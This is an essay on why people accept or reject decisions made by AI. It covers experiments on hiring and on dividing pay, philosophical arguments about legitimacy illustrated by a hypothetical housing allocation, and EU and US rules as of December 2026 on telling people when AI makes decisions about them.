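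People interviewed by an AI may have applied for different jobs from those interviewed by a human, so Chun and colleagues also recruited 195 people whose interviews had involved both an AI and a human evaluator. They randomly assigned each person to recall either the AI or the human. People again felt less respected by the AI (d = 0.61), and this difference was larger than the one for bias (d = 0.32). In a further study, the feeling that AI overlooks people's individual characteristics helped explain why they felt less respected.

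A company may not make AI more acceptable by proving that it is unbiased, because an employee can believe that the AI treated everyone alike and still feel that it paid no attention to her.

### Why do people care about procedure?

Psychologists disagreed about why people value fair procedures well before companies used AI to judge people. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews research that the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began in the 1970s. They distinguished power over the final result (decision control) from power over the evidence and arguments (process control). Someone who goes to court gives up decision control to a judge but keeps some process control by presenting a case. On this account, people want a say because it helps them get a good result or prevent a mistake.

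The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also learn from procedures where they stand in a group. An authority that listens to someone and treats them politely shows them that they are a respected member, even if it then rules against them. On this account, people value a hearing for more than its effect on the result.

MacCoun describes a case that supports Lind and Tyler. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced quick, non-binding arbitration hearings for car accident claims worth up to $15,000, hoping to reduce the burden on its courts. Instead, the share of cases that ended in a private settlement fell from 92% to 45%, because people chose a hearing. Both parties said that telling their side mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down.

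But people may want to tell their side because they think it will help them win. Hildreth, Moore and Blader argue in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (2014) that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. The New Jersey litigants could have thought this too, even if they ranked winning lower when a researcher asked.

Varying how often the AI makes mistakes would test the two accounts. If people value an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should value it much more when the AI makes many errors. If they value it as a sign of respect, the error rate should matter little.

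### Does an appeal matter more when the AI makes more mistakes?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran this test with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each made eight choices between two hypothetical hiring systems, saying which they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features of every system:

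- who decided: the AI alone, a human after the AI had screened applicants, or a human after suggestions from the AI
- whether it wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants
- whether it gave a meaningful explanation
- whether applicants could ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human would review a rejection on appeal
- whether an independent organisation audited it for bias

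Because the features varied independently, Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people chose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised that chance by 28.5 percentage points. The table compares this with the effects of the other features, and shows how much those effects changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (points) | Change in that value as errors rose (90% confidence interval) |
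|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
| Human evaluation from the start | 12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

People valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They preferred the human even when the two systems made the same number of mistakes. Doubts about competence do not easily explain that preference, unless people disbelieved the figures. In 2023, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues reported four studies in which people in the role of applicants also rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by a human, whether or not the human had an algorithm's help.

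The value of an appeal grew by only 0.1 points as the share of qualified applicants the AI wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%. It should have grown by roughly 14 points if appeals mattered only for correcting mistakes and applicants expected them to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Each percentage point off the rate of wrongful rejections was worth about 1.4 points, so an appeal should have been worth about 7 points at the 10% rate and about 21 points at the 30% rate.

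Perhaps applicants thought appeals almost never succeed. That would explain why the value didn't grow, but not why an appeal was worth 15.6 points in the first place.

Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to show that these values stayed about the same, and not just that the study had failed to detect a change. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. A feature passed if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within that range. Appeals, human evaluation from the start and the bias audit all passed, as did explanations, which they analysed separately.

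Human involvement failed because its interval reached −6.7. This failure doesn't support the error-correction account, which predicts that human involvement becomes more valuable as errors rise, because its value fell instead. The evidence for that fall is also weak. The advantage of having a human was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, and the change was not significant in another standard statistical model.

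Wang and colleagues claim only that their results are "consistent with" people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. The experiment didn't measure whether applicants wanted respect, and a general distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern. Applicants may also have expected appeals to work less well at a firm whose AI makes many mistakes, which could offset the greater need for them. Even the best system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, so appeals always had errors to correct.

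People might also have counted each system's attractive features without thinking about how they interact. They would then value appeals the same at every error rate, whatever their reason for wanting them. All the choices were hypothetical and the appeals cost nothing, so it was easy to treat appeals as an extra benefit.

### A human who can change the rules

Two laboratory experiments in early 2020 varied whether a human could depart from a fixed rule. This separated the desire for a human to decide from the desire for a human to be present.

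Students worked in pairs, earning 10 cents for every on-screen slider they moved to the correct position in eight minutes. A computer then doubled one randomly chosen partner's earnings and put both partners' money into a shared pot. There were several defensible ways to divide the pot, such as equally or according to work. Other students, called deciders, had each chosen one of six rules for dividing it, and the computer had drawn one of their choices at random.

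Before starting work, and without knowing the rule, the workers could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it. In the first experiment, they chose between a computer that had to follow the rule and a human who could replace the rule after seeing how each worker had done. In the second, the human could still do this, but would lose the entire €10 fee for doing so.

| Workers' choice | Human free to change the rule | Human who pays to change the rule |
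|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 14% |
| Computer | 18% | 19% |
| No preference | 27% | 67% |

Workers no longer favored the human once that person had a strong reason to follow the rule. This suggests that workers wanted someone with discretion, and that few would pay even 10 cents just to have a human apply a rule. But each experiment had only about 60 workers, all from a technical university.

Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about year-end bonuses. They judged processes led by an algorithm less fair than processes led by people (d = 0.47), even though one of the algorithm-led processes let the HR team adjust each bonus by up to 10%. Letting staff make small adjustments may not be enough to make people feel that a human decided.

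Workers may have had a more practical reason to want a human to have discretion. They didn't know the rule, and one of the six possible rules gave everything to the winner, so a human who could replace the rule offered some protection against a bad one. Chugunova and Luhan's participants, most of whom preferred an algorithm, may have felt less need for that protection because they knew the algorithm's decisions came from a large survey.

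Only 4 of the 20 human deciders who were free to change the rule did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally chosen. These four seem to have been enforcing their own view of fairness, not responding to individual workers as the workers may have hoped. No worker could choose an AI that could make exceptions, so the experiments can't show whether people want discretion from any decider or only from a human.

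They also offer only indirect evidence on whether people want someone to answer for the result. Few workers wanted a human who followed the rule, even though they could have blamed that person. But that person had little control over the division, so blaming them may have seemed pointless.

### Would better AI make the label matter less?

If doubts about competence were the only cause, aversion to AI decisions would fade as AI improved and people noticed. The preference for a human even when error rates are equal suggests that other causes matter too. In the table, better performance means fewer mistakes.

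| Cause | Should better performance make the label effect fade? |
|---|---|
| Doubts about competence | Yes, once people know about the improvement and believe it. |
| Opacity | Not by itself. An accurate AI can be just as hard to understand. |
| Fear that the AI ignores individual circumstances | Partly. It should fade if the AI visibly takes them into account, but not among people who think only a human can do so. |
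| Wish to correct mistakes | Yes in theory, because there is less to correct. But Wang and colleagues found that people valued appeals just as much at a 10% error rate as at 30%. |
| Wish for a respectful hearing | No. An AI can reach the right result without making people feel heard. |
| Wish for discretion | Not by itself. The AI would also need the power to make exceptions, and people would have to trust it with that power. |
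| Wish for someone to answer for the result | No. This depends on whether a person or organisation takes responsibility. |
| Plain dislike of algorithms | No. It remains even when people think the AI is as good as a human, though familiarity might weaken it. |

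## Can it be right to reject a good decision because an AI made it?

A town has 20 subsidised flats to let, and 60 families qualify for one. In four imagined cases, an elected housing committee, a lottery, a town hall official or an AI chooses the tenants. The same 20 families happen to get the flats each time.

Rosa's family doesn't get a flat. If she complains that a family with less need got one, her complaint is equally strong in all four versions. To object to the AI's list but not the committee's, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on who got the flats. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether she could have a good one.

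### When does it matter how the list came about?

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three kinds of procedural justice:

- **Perfect:** There is a separate standard for a fair result, and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose first.
- **Imperfect:** There is a separate standard, but no procedure always meets it. A court should convict only the guilty, but even a careful court sometimes convicts an innocent person.
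- **Pure:** There is no separate standard, so a fair procedure makes its result fair, whatever the result is. If people freely place fair bets, the losers can't complain that the winnings are unfair.

Which kind applies to the flats depends on what the town wants to achieve. If it wants the flats to go to the families who have waited longest, anyone with the waiting list can check the result, so Rosa doesn't need to know who produced it.

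If the flats should go to the families in greatest need, there may be a right answer, but no procedure is sure to find it. Rosa could judge the result directly if she knew enough about the other 59 families. She probably doesn't, so knowing who chose the tenants gives her some evidence of whether they chose well.

Now suppose all 60 families have equally strong claims. No choice of 20 is then fairer than any other, and a lottery is fair because it gives every family the same chance. Rawls stressed that someone has to carry out the procedure, so it isn't enough that a lottery could have produced the same names. If the AI took the first 20 families in a file, it treated the other 40 unfairly. Rosa's objection is then to the missing draw and not to the AI, because she would have no complaint if the AI had run a proper random draw.

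Many real decisions are harder to classify. Families differ in need, but reasonable people disagree about how to compare a damp bedroom with a disabled child or ten years of waiting. Rawls thought much of social and economic policy was like this. Several policies may be acceptable, and one of them becomes just when a properly authorised legislature enacts it. He called this quasi-pure procedural justice. On this view, the committee's choice could be just and the AI's identical choice unjust, if the town gave only the committee the right to choose among acceptable answers.

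### What if only results count?

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure's legitimacy only by its results. Pure proceduralists judge it by qualities that don't depend on the results, such as whether the people affected can understand the procedure and contribute to it. Mixed theories, including Danaher's, use both criteria.

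The philosopher Richard Arneson is an instrumentalist. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that when democracy is legitimate, this is because it produces better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. His case against a basic right to a democratic say, as *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* sets it out, runs roughly as follows:

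1. Only good results can justify a right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives.
2. A right to a democratic say gives people such power.
3. A basic right is one whose justification doesn't depend on its results.
4. Therefore, nobody has a basic right to a democratic say.

Someone could doubt the second premise, because one vote among thousands rarely changes anything. An instrumentalist can reply that voters together control the lives of people who voted the other way, so each voter shares in a great deal of power.

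If the argument works, the committee's only claim to choose the tenants is that it chooses well, so an AI that chose better over time would have a stronger claim. Danaher objects that a pure instrumentalist might have to approve of mistreating witnesses if this made trials more accurate. But he also points out that an instrumentalist can count the witnesses' suffering as one of the results.

On this view, the label effect is an error unless the author is evidence of quality. Suppose the town's officials have chosen well 90% of the time and its AI 70% of the time. Before looking at the list, Rosa should be 20 percentage points less confident in it if the AI wrote it. Suppose an inspector who judges lists correctly 95% of the time then approves it. Rosa should now be 99.4% sure the list is good if officials wrote it and 97.8% sure if the AI did, a difference of less than 2 points. If the AI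 had the better record, she should trust its list more than the officials'.

Knowing whether an AI or a person made a decision is therefore most informative when nobody can check the result. It can also reveal a risk of repeated mistakes that an accuracy score leaves out. If 50 towns use the same AI and it misjudges families like Rosa's, she may lose out in all 50, whereas 50 officials would probably make different mistakes.

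An AI's moral leanings also affect its decisions. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four leading language models on moral dilemmas, including whether to save five patients by sacrificing one who would otherwise survive. Claude was very hesitant to do so, while the other three were willing. A town that switches from one model to another could therefore change its priorities without a vote. Officials have moral views too, but a town can question its officials and replace them one at a time.

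Arneson's test is about how a procedure performs over time, not a single decision. An instrumentalist could therefore be glad that the right families got the flats and still want to stop using an AI that had chosen them by luck.

### Does being good at deciding entitle anyone to decide?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask readers to imagine a friend who wastes her money on impulse purchases and risky investments. You are an excellent investor and care about her, so you would manage her money better than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to take control of it.

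An instrumentalist could say that this example is misleading. The friend owns her money, and if you leave it alone, she will decide what to do with it. But none of the 60 families owns the flats, and somebody has to choose the tenants. The example shows that competence is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't show who should choose the tenants.

Stone and Mittelstadt build on a distinction the philosopher Seth Lazar draws in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) between what power is used for, how the powerful use it, and who has the right to use it. An AI that finds the neediest families through a careful and consistent procedure does well on the first two, but the question of who has the right to decide remains open.

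The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that giving people an equal say lets them see that they are being treated as equals. People disagree about what justice requires, and they tend to understand their own interests better than other people's and to favour them. If one group's judgement always prevails, everyone else has reason to think that their interests count for less, even if the group means well. On this account, the committee has an advantage over both the AI and the unelected official, even when all three choose the same families.

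But an elected committee doesn't give people equal influence either, since its members have far more power over the flats than Rosa does. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality is a good reason to prefer representative government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that giving elected politicians wide discretion between elections is hard to reconcile with equality. The lottery seems to do better on equality, because no one has any influence over it.

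A defender of equal say can reply that the lottery only looks equal, because someone has already decided to hold it and whom to include. People need an equal say over those choices, and over who makes them. They have one, indirectly, if they can vote out the council that appoints the committee or sets the rules of the lottery. They could have the same indirect say over an AI if the council chose it, set its priorities and could stop using it.

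It would not be true if a software company effectively made those choices. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret algorithm that helps American judges decide whether to detain people before trial. The chief executive of the company that makes it could influence decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

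*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a version of the argument for AI systems in general. On the democratic view, nobody can prove which values should constrain an AI, so people need a political justification instead of a theoretical one. Giving everyone affected a say in those values is supposed to provide it. The argument doesn't assume that a vote finds the right values. Where people are certain about what is right, as they might be about whether to ignore a family's skin colour, this reason for holding a vote disappears.

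### Could everyone reasonably accept an AI's authority?

The philosopher David Estlund agrees that some people are better than others at finding good policies, but denies that this entitles them to rule. The argument he resists, in Danaher's version, is:

1. Some results are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by their results.
2. Some people are better than others at recognising good results.
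3. Giving those people most or all of the power makes a procedure more likely to be legitimate.
4. Therefore, power should go to the people who know best.

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. Replacing "people" with "AI systems" in the second and third steps gives an argument for letting an AI choose the tenants.

Estlund rejects the inference that someone who knows best should therefore have power over others. According to Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund defines a legitimate state as one that may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. That process has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one. A reasonable person can doubt that a supposed expert knows best, so the expert's knowledge alone doesn't justify obeying them.

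Estlund argues that if fairness alone gave decisions authority, a society could settle every question by tossing a coin. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. His view would count against the lottery if some of the 60 families clearly needed a flat more than others.

Estlund's argument depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If only people who already accept democracy count, his conclusion follows too easily, but if almost everybody counts, someone will object to every procedure, including democracy. Estlund replies that giving some people authority over others needs a justification that an equal vote doesn't, because an equal vote doesn't rank any citizen's judgement above another's.

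When a whole town defers to an AI, the people who train and configure it gain power over the rest, even though this might seem less insulting than deferring to a panel of experts because no citizen ranks above another. Reasonable people can also doubt the AI's moral judgement, especially when leading models give different answers on whether to sacrifice one patient for five. They have much less reason to doubt it when a council has already decided how much each kind of need should count and the AI only adds up the points.

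Reasonable people who accept an AI's authority in principle may still disagree about how to set it up. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of predicting who will reoffend. A stricter system jails more people who would not have reoffended, and a more lenient one releases more people who will. Shared principles such as equal rights don't settle how many mistakes of each kind to accept. Stone and Mittelstadt think such principles can settle more when a system affects the basic structure of society, or when the people it affects have similar beliefs, as members of one profession might.

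In a 2024 paper, Stone and Mittelstadt called the main philosophical theories of legitimacy "ill-suited" to judging automated decisions. They are more hopeful in the version published in 2025, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, where they conclude that consent and shared public reasons can make some systems legitimate, and that democratic authorisation is more promising and applies more widely.

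### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His worry is not that machines will seize power. It is that people will hand over more and more decisions for good reasons and end up with a government they can't follow. His argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them.
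2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher compares this to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so books may end up next to kitchen equipment. Workers understand that this saves space and time, but they need the algorithm to find anything because nobody could keep track of where everything is. Danaher thinks this level of understanding is not enough when a government has power over people. Rosa has to be able to examine and dispute the factors the AI uses, not just know that it "finds the families in greatest need".

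Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they might be less biased than officials, although they can also copy officials' biases. He also doesn't think human review solves the problem, because reviewers can't understand a system that is too complex. If only specialists can understand the system, citizens have to trust them, and algocracy becomes epistocracy, or rule by experts.

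Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't enough to make a government illegitimate. When human rulers hide their reasons, the harm comes from the resulting violation of their duties to the public and the public's rights against them. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov therefore thinks that standards for human governments don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that critics need a new explanation of why rule by algorithm is illegitimate.

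A council has duties even if the algorithm it uses has none. If Rosa can't find out why she was passed over, she can still blame the council for choosing a system that nobody can explain. This preserves much of Danaher's conclusion, but it moves the objection from the AI to the people who put it in charge. The same objection would apply to a council that relied on an official's unexplained instincts.

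### Who is owed an explanation?

Lazar argues that people need explanations to tell whether those who govern them have the right to do so and are following the rules. In one of his examples, a town secretly selects 100 residents at random to issue fines for littering, and keeps no record of the selection. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish but can't prove they were selected. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give these residents authority, because authority partly depends on people being able to know about it.

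He doesn't ask the town to explain every calculation inside an AI. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out:

- what rules and evidence the system used
- whether it treated similar cases alike
- whether a small change in the data would have changed the result
- who made the important choices, and who authorised them to do so.

The third item matters even when the decision is good. If a trivial change, such as rounding Rosa's income to the nearest hundred pounds, would have reordered the list, the right families got their flats partly by luck. Lazar wants those in power to get decisions right reliably and for the right reasons.

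He also thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community, not only to the person the decision affects. If the decision was right, Rosa may have no complaint of her own. But she and her neighbours can still complain together that someone has used public power without permission or outside the rules.

Many people would prefer an accurate AI to one that can explain itself, just as a patient would surely choose a mysterious drug that works over a well-understood drug that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test drugs in trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Government decisions often lack these features. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicted another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

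Lazar's reasons for demanding an explanation would be weaker if a town could follow up each family and show that the AI's choices consistently did the most to improve children's health. But they would not disappear, because he thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

Critics also point out that humans can't always explain their decisions and often invent reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that he isn't asking for access to anyone's mind. An official can show which rules she applied, what evidence she had and who appointed her, and an institution could supply the same information about an AI. His argument therefore holds humans and AIs to the same standard, and some human officials would fail it.

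*Beyond transparency* (2025) shifts attention further from single cases to whole systems. It argues that publishing technical details leaves the public dependent on experts, and that there is a similar problem with explaining what would have changed the result, such as telling Rosa that she would have got a flat with one more child. It proposes that governments justify how a system distributes benefits and burdens, using standards that politicians have set and the public can dispute. This might help Rosa less with her own appeal, but it would help her neighbours decide whether the system should exist.

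### Should the judge be someone who could be judged?

Under the right conditions, these arguments would allow an AI to decide. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason to object even to an AI that is better than people in every measurable way. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant. They conclude that courts will be ready for robot judges only when they also have robot defendants.

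In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversal serves further purposes, which a legal system might achieve in other ways. For example, one purpose might be to stop judges from being careless with other people's lives. Human judges may need to feel at risk themselves to take care, but careful design and testing might make an AI judge just as careful.

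Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversal makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. An AI could reduce a sentence, but on their view that would not be mercy.

This argument is more convincing for criminal courts than for allocating flats. A judge who shows mercy to a defendant doesn't usually have to punish someone else in his place. But if an official makes an exception for Rosa, another family loses its home. The official may also own a house and never need a subsidised flat, so a human decision doesn't guarantee role-reversal. And nobody seems to think a housing lottery is unfair because it lacks role-reversal. Role-reversal may matter only when a decision passes judgement on a person.

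### Is there a right to a human decision?

If role-reversal or some other argument showed that people are entitled to a human judge, governments might have to guarantee one. The legal scholar Aziz Huq opposes a general right of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that Europe has adopted the idea and American law is moving towards it, although nobody has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each possible justification for the right inadequate. He suggests a right to better decisions instead, whether humans or machines make them.

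Under Huq's proposal, Rosa could object that the AI had ignored evidence or made too many mistakes, but she could not object just because it was an AI. The proposal would also protect her from bad officials, which a right to a human decision would not.

One difficulty with a right to a better decision is that people have to agree on what "better" means. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that machines will improve on human decisions because human decisions are so flawed. They argue that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that this comparison leaves out. The other difficulty is that the right doesn't settle who is entitled to make the decision. A defender of Huq could reply that a right to a human decision doesn't either, because it allows any human to decide, including one with no authority.

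*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) considers several reasons for having this existing right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. Adams-Prassl proposes legal tools that strengthen people's own ability to act, because he doubts that putting a human somewhere in the process can still do so. One such tool might be a right to challenge a decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for one modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly when it decides their cases.

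### Is the problem the AI, or what is missing?

Most of these arguments ask for something that an AI-run procedure could have and a human one could lack.

| What the argument asks for | Could an AI-run procedure have it? | Could a human one lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| An equal say (Christiano) | Yes, if elected representatives set its priorities and can stop using it. | Yes, if an unelected official sets the priorities. |
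| Acceptability to all reasonable views (Estlund) | Perhaps, if it only applies priorities that people have already voted on. | Yes, if experts rule because they claim to know best. |
| Participation and understanding (Danaher) | Yes for a simple points system, but this is much harder for a large model. | Yes, if a committee meets in private. |
| Explanations and accountability (Lazar) | Yes, if named people have to explain and defend its decisions. | Yes, if an official gives no reasons. |
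| A judge who could be judged (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | No. | Yes, if the official will never face such a decision. |

A human signature can add little to an AI's decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a planned system in Nevada in which an AI would read the evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it and revise it if they didn't, in which case the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. The system was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

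Officially, a human would decide every case. But a referee can agree with the AI in five minutes, while disagreeing creates more work and risks an investigation. Someone who lost their benefits might be better off with an openly automated decision, if it came with full reasons and an appeal to a person with three hours to review it.

Two recent papers on administrative law suggest how to divide the work between AI and elected politicians. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a government agency must be accurate, but that its authority also depends on legality, reasons, transparency, participation and review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that a choice between competing values needs democratic backing, which no technical system can provide, however capable. But an AI could show who would win and lose under each option, and politicians could then choose.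 In the case of the flats, the council would vote on how to weigh overcrowding against time on the waiting list, and the AI would apply those weights. The same paper warns that an AI could also manipulate the debate by how it presents the options.

Some objections to AI itself remain. In *Political authority and expertise*, Peter discusses the view that nobody can give you binding orders unless you can hold them accountable. Rosa can demand an apology from an official or campaign for the official's dismissal, but it isn't clear what holding an AI accountable would involve. If this view is right, any authority must belong to the people or institution behind the AI.

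German constitutional law supports the same conclusion. As Engel explains, it normally allows only public officials to use the state's powers, and their appointments must be traceable to an elected parliament. The state can sometimes give such powers to private bodies, but it has to justify doing so, for instance by citing their greater expertise. An AI could presumably help an official under these rules, but making it the sole decision-maker would be harder to justify.

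Lazar also worries about self-government. He imagines someone who follows an astrologer in every important choice and happens to have a very good life. That person seems less in control of their life than someone who made the same choices for reasons they understood. Similarly, a town that gets excellent results from an AI nobody understands may govern itself less than it used to. This is a reason to limit how many decisions the town hands over, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether one list of tenants should stand.

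### Should the town tear up the list?

If the town never authorised the AI to choose the tenants, but the AI chose the families in greatest need, cancelling its decision would take flats away from 20 families who should have them. In Stone and Mittelstadt's more extreme example, it was permissible for the apartheid government of South Africa to enforce the law against murder because preventing murder mattered so much, even though the government was illegitimate and enforcing that law didn't change that.

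The town could likewise let the 20 families move in and still take the job away from the AI. Rosa can object to an AI making the decision without claiming that she deserves a flat.

Sometimes the town should start again. If the families had equal claims and the AI didn't draw lots, drawing lots now is the only way to give everyone a fair chance. The town may also need a new decision if the council never chose between several acceptable ways of measuring need, because the AI then made a choice that belonged to the town. And if nobody can tell whether the AI chose well, the town can't justify keeping the list by saying the result was good.

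### Why isn't popularity enough?

None of these arguments implies that an AI's authority depends on how many people like its decisions. People may reject a fair decision because they dislike those who benefit, as some Germans perhaps did when they read that prisoners would get vaccines first. They may also wrongly believe that the AI is inaccurate or that nobody can appeal.

Popularity can be just as misleading. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations before the public learned of their misconduct. They think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because companies keep many of them secret, people stop questioning the ones they use every day, and computers can seem more objective than they are.

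People's wish for a say doesn't prove that they are entitled to one either. Engel describes an experiment in which students earned money and paid a 30% tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay extra to influence which organisations got it. Students paid more for a system that gave them more influence, and they were also more honest about their taxes under it. But most students correctly expected other people to favour organisations that the students also found acceptable. Engel concludes that the students wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. That fits Arneson's theory as a description of what people want, but people can be entitled to something they value only for its results.

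Public opinion still matters in practice. Campaigns against sweatshops put pressure on Nike and Apple, and Stone and Mittelstadt think public disapproval can similarly push the owners of automated systems to behave better. Widespread anger is a good reason to investigate an AI, though it doesn't settle what the investigation should find.

Actual consent differs from approval because it can change what someone is allowed to do. Suppose two brothers inherit their mother's furniture and agree to let an AI divide it. Neither can later complain merely because an AI divided it. But if one brother had used the AI without asking the other, the second brother could reject even a perfectly fair division, because he owned part of the furniture and never agreed to let an AI decide.

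Stone and Mittelstadt say that consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Someone who doesn't know that an AI is deciding can't consent to it. A defendant can't choose a different court, and a parent may have no other school nearby. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so their consent is often least meaningful for the most important decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore think that consent works best for low-stakes decisions.

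Companies may not always need fresh consent from their staff. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a firm's existing legal powers, such as hiring and firing, are legitimate, and its power to set bonuses may be too. But if the firm buys an AI whose maker decides what counts as good performance, the maker gains a new power over the staff, and someone has to justify it. Approval from most of the staff would not be enough, because they can't consent on behalf of the rest.

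## Must people be told, even if telling them lowers acceptance?

People who don't know that an AI made a decision can't ask for a person to review it. But in the bonus example, the firm expects approval to fall from 60% to 52% if it discloses the AI's role. Whether it may legally withhold that information depends on where its staff work, and some of the most important disclosure duties don't apply yet.

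### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | Who must hear about the AI, and when | Does AI advice to a human count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Articles 13–15 and 22 | People facing an automated decision with serious effects: when the organisation collects their data, within a month if it got the data elsewhere, and when they ask | Only if the human relies on it heavily | Applies since 2018 |
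| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom a high-risk system makes decisions or helps to make them | Yes | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal directly with an AI system, at the latest when they first do so, and audiences of some AI-made content | The duty isn't about decisions | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who ask about a harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | Yes | Not postponed, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 |
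| New York City Local Law 144 | Job candidates and employees seeking promotion who live in the city, at least 10 business days before | Only if it outweighs or overrides everything else | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California privacy regulations | Consumers, including workers and job applicants, before a business uses the system for a significant decision | Not if a human genuinely reviews it | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |

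Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must tell people that a machine makes the decision, roughly how the system works and what the consequences could be. People can usually also give their side, contest the result and insist that a human step in.

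In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid all this by having an employee sign each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

In 2025 the court also ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the agency had used their data. Providing a mathematical formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the agency claims that this information is a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh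 that claim against the customer's rights.

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, managing staff, education and credit. Article 26(11) covers AI that only helps a human decide, so it would apply to many cases that the GDPR doesn't cover. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by 16 months because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Even after December 2027, a private firm can keep using an older system without these duties as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

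Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, in the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, so it still applies when a human makes the decision. Legislators kept the article's start date of August 2026 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it yet. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article's effect to be limited anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

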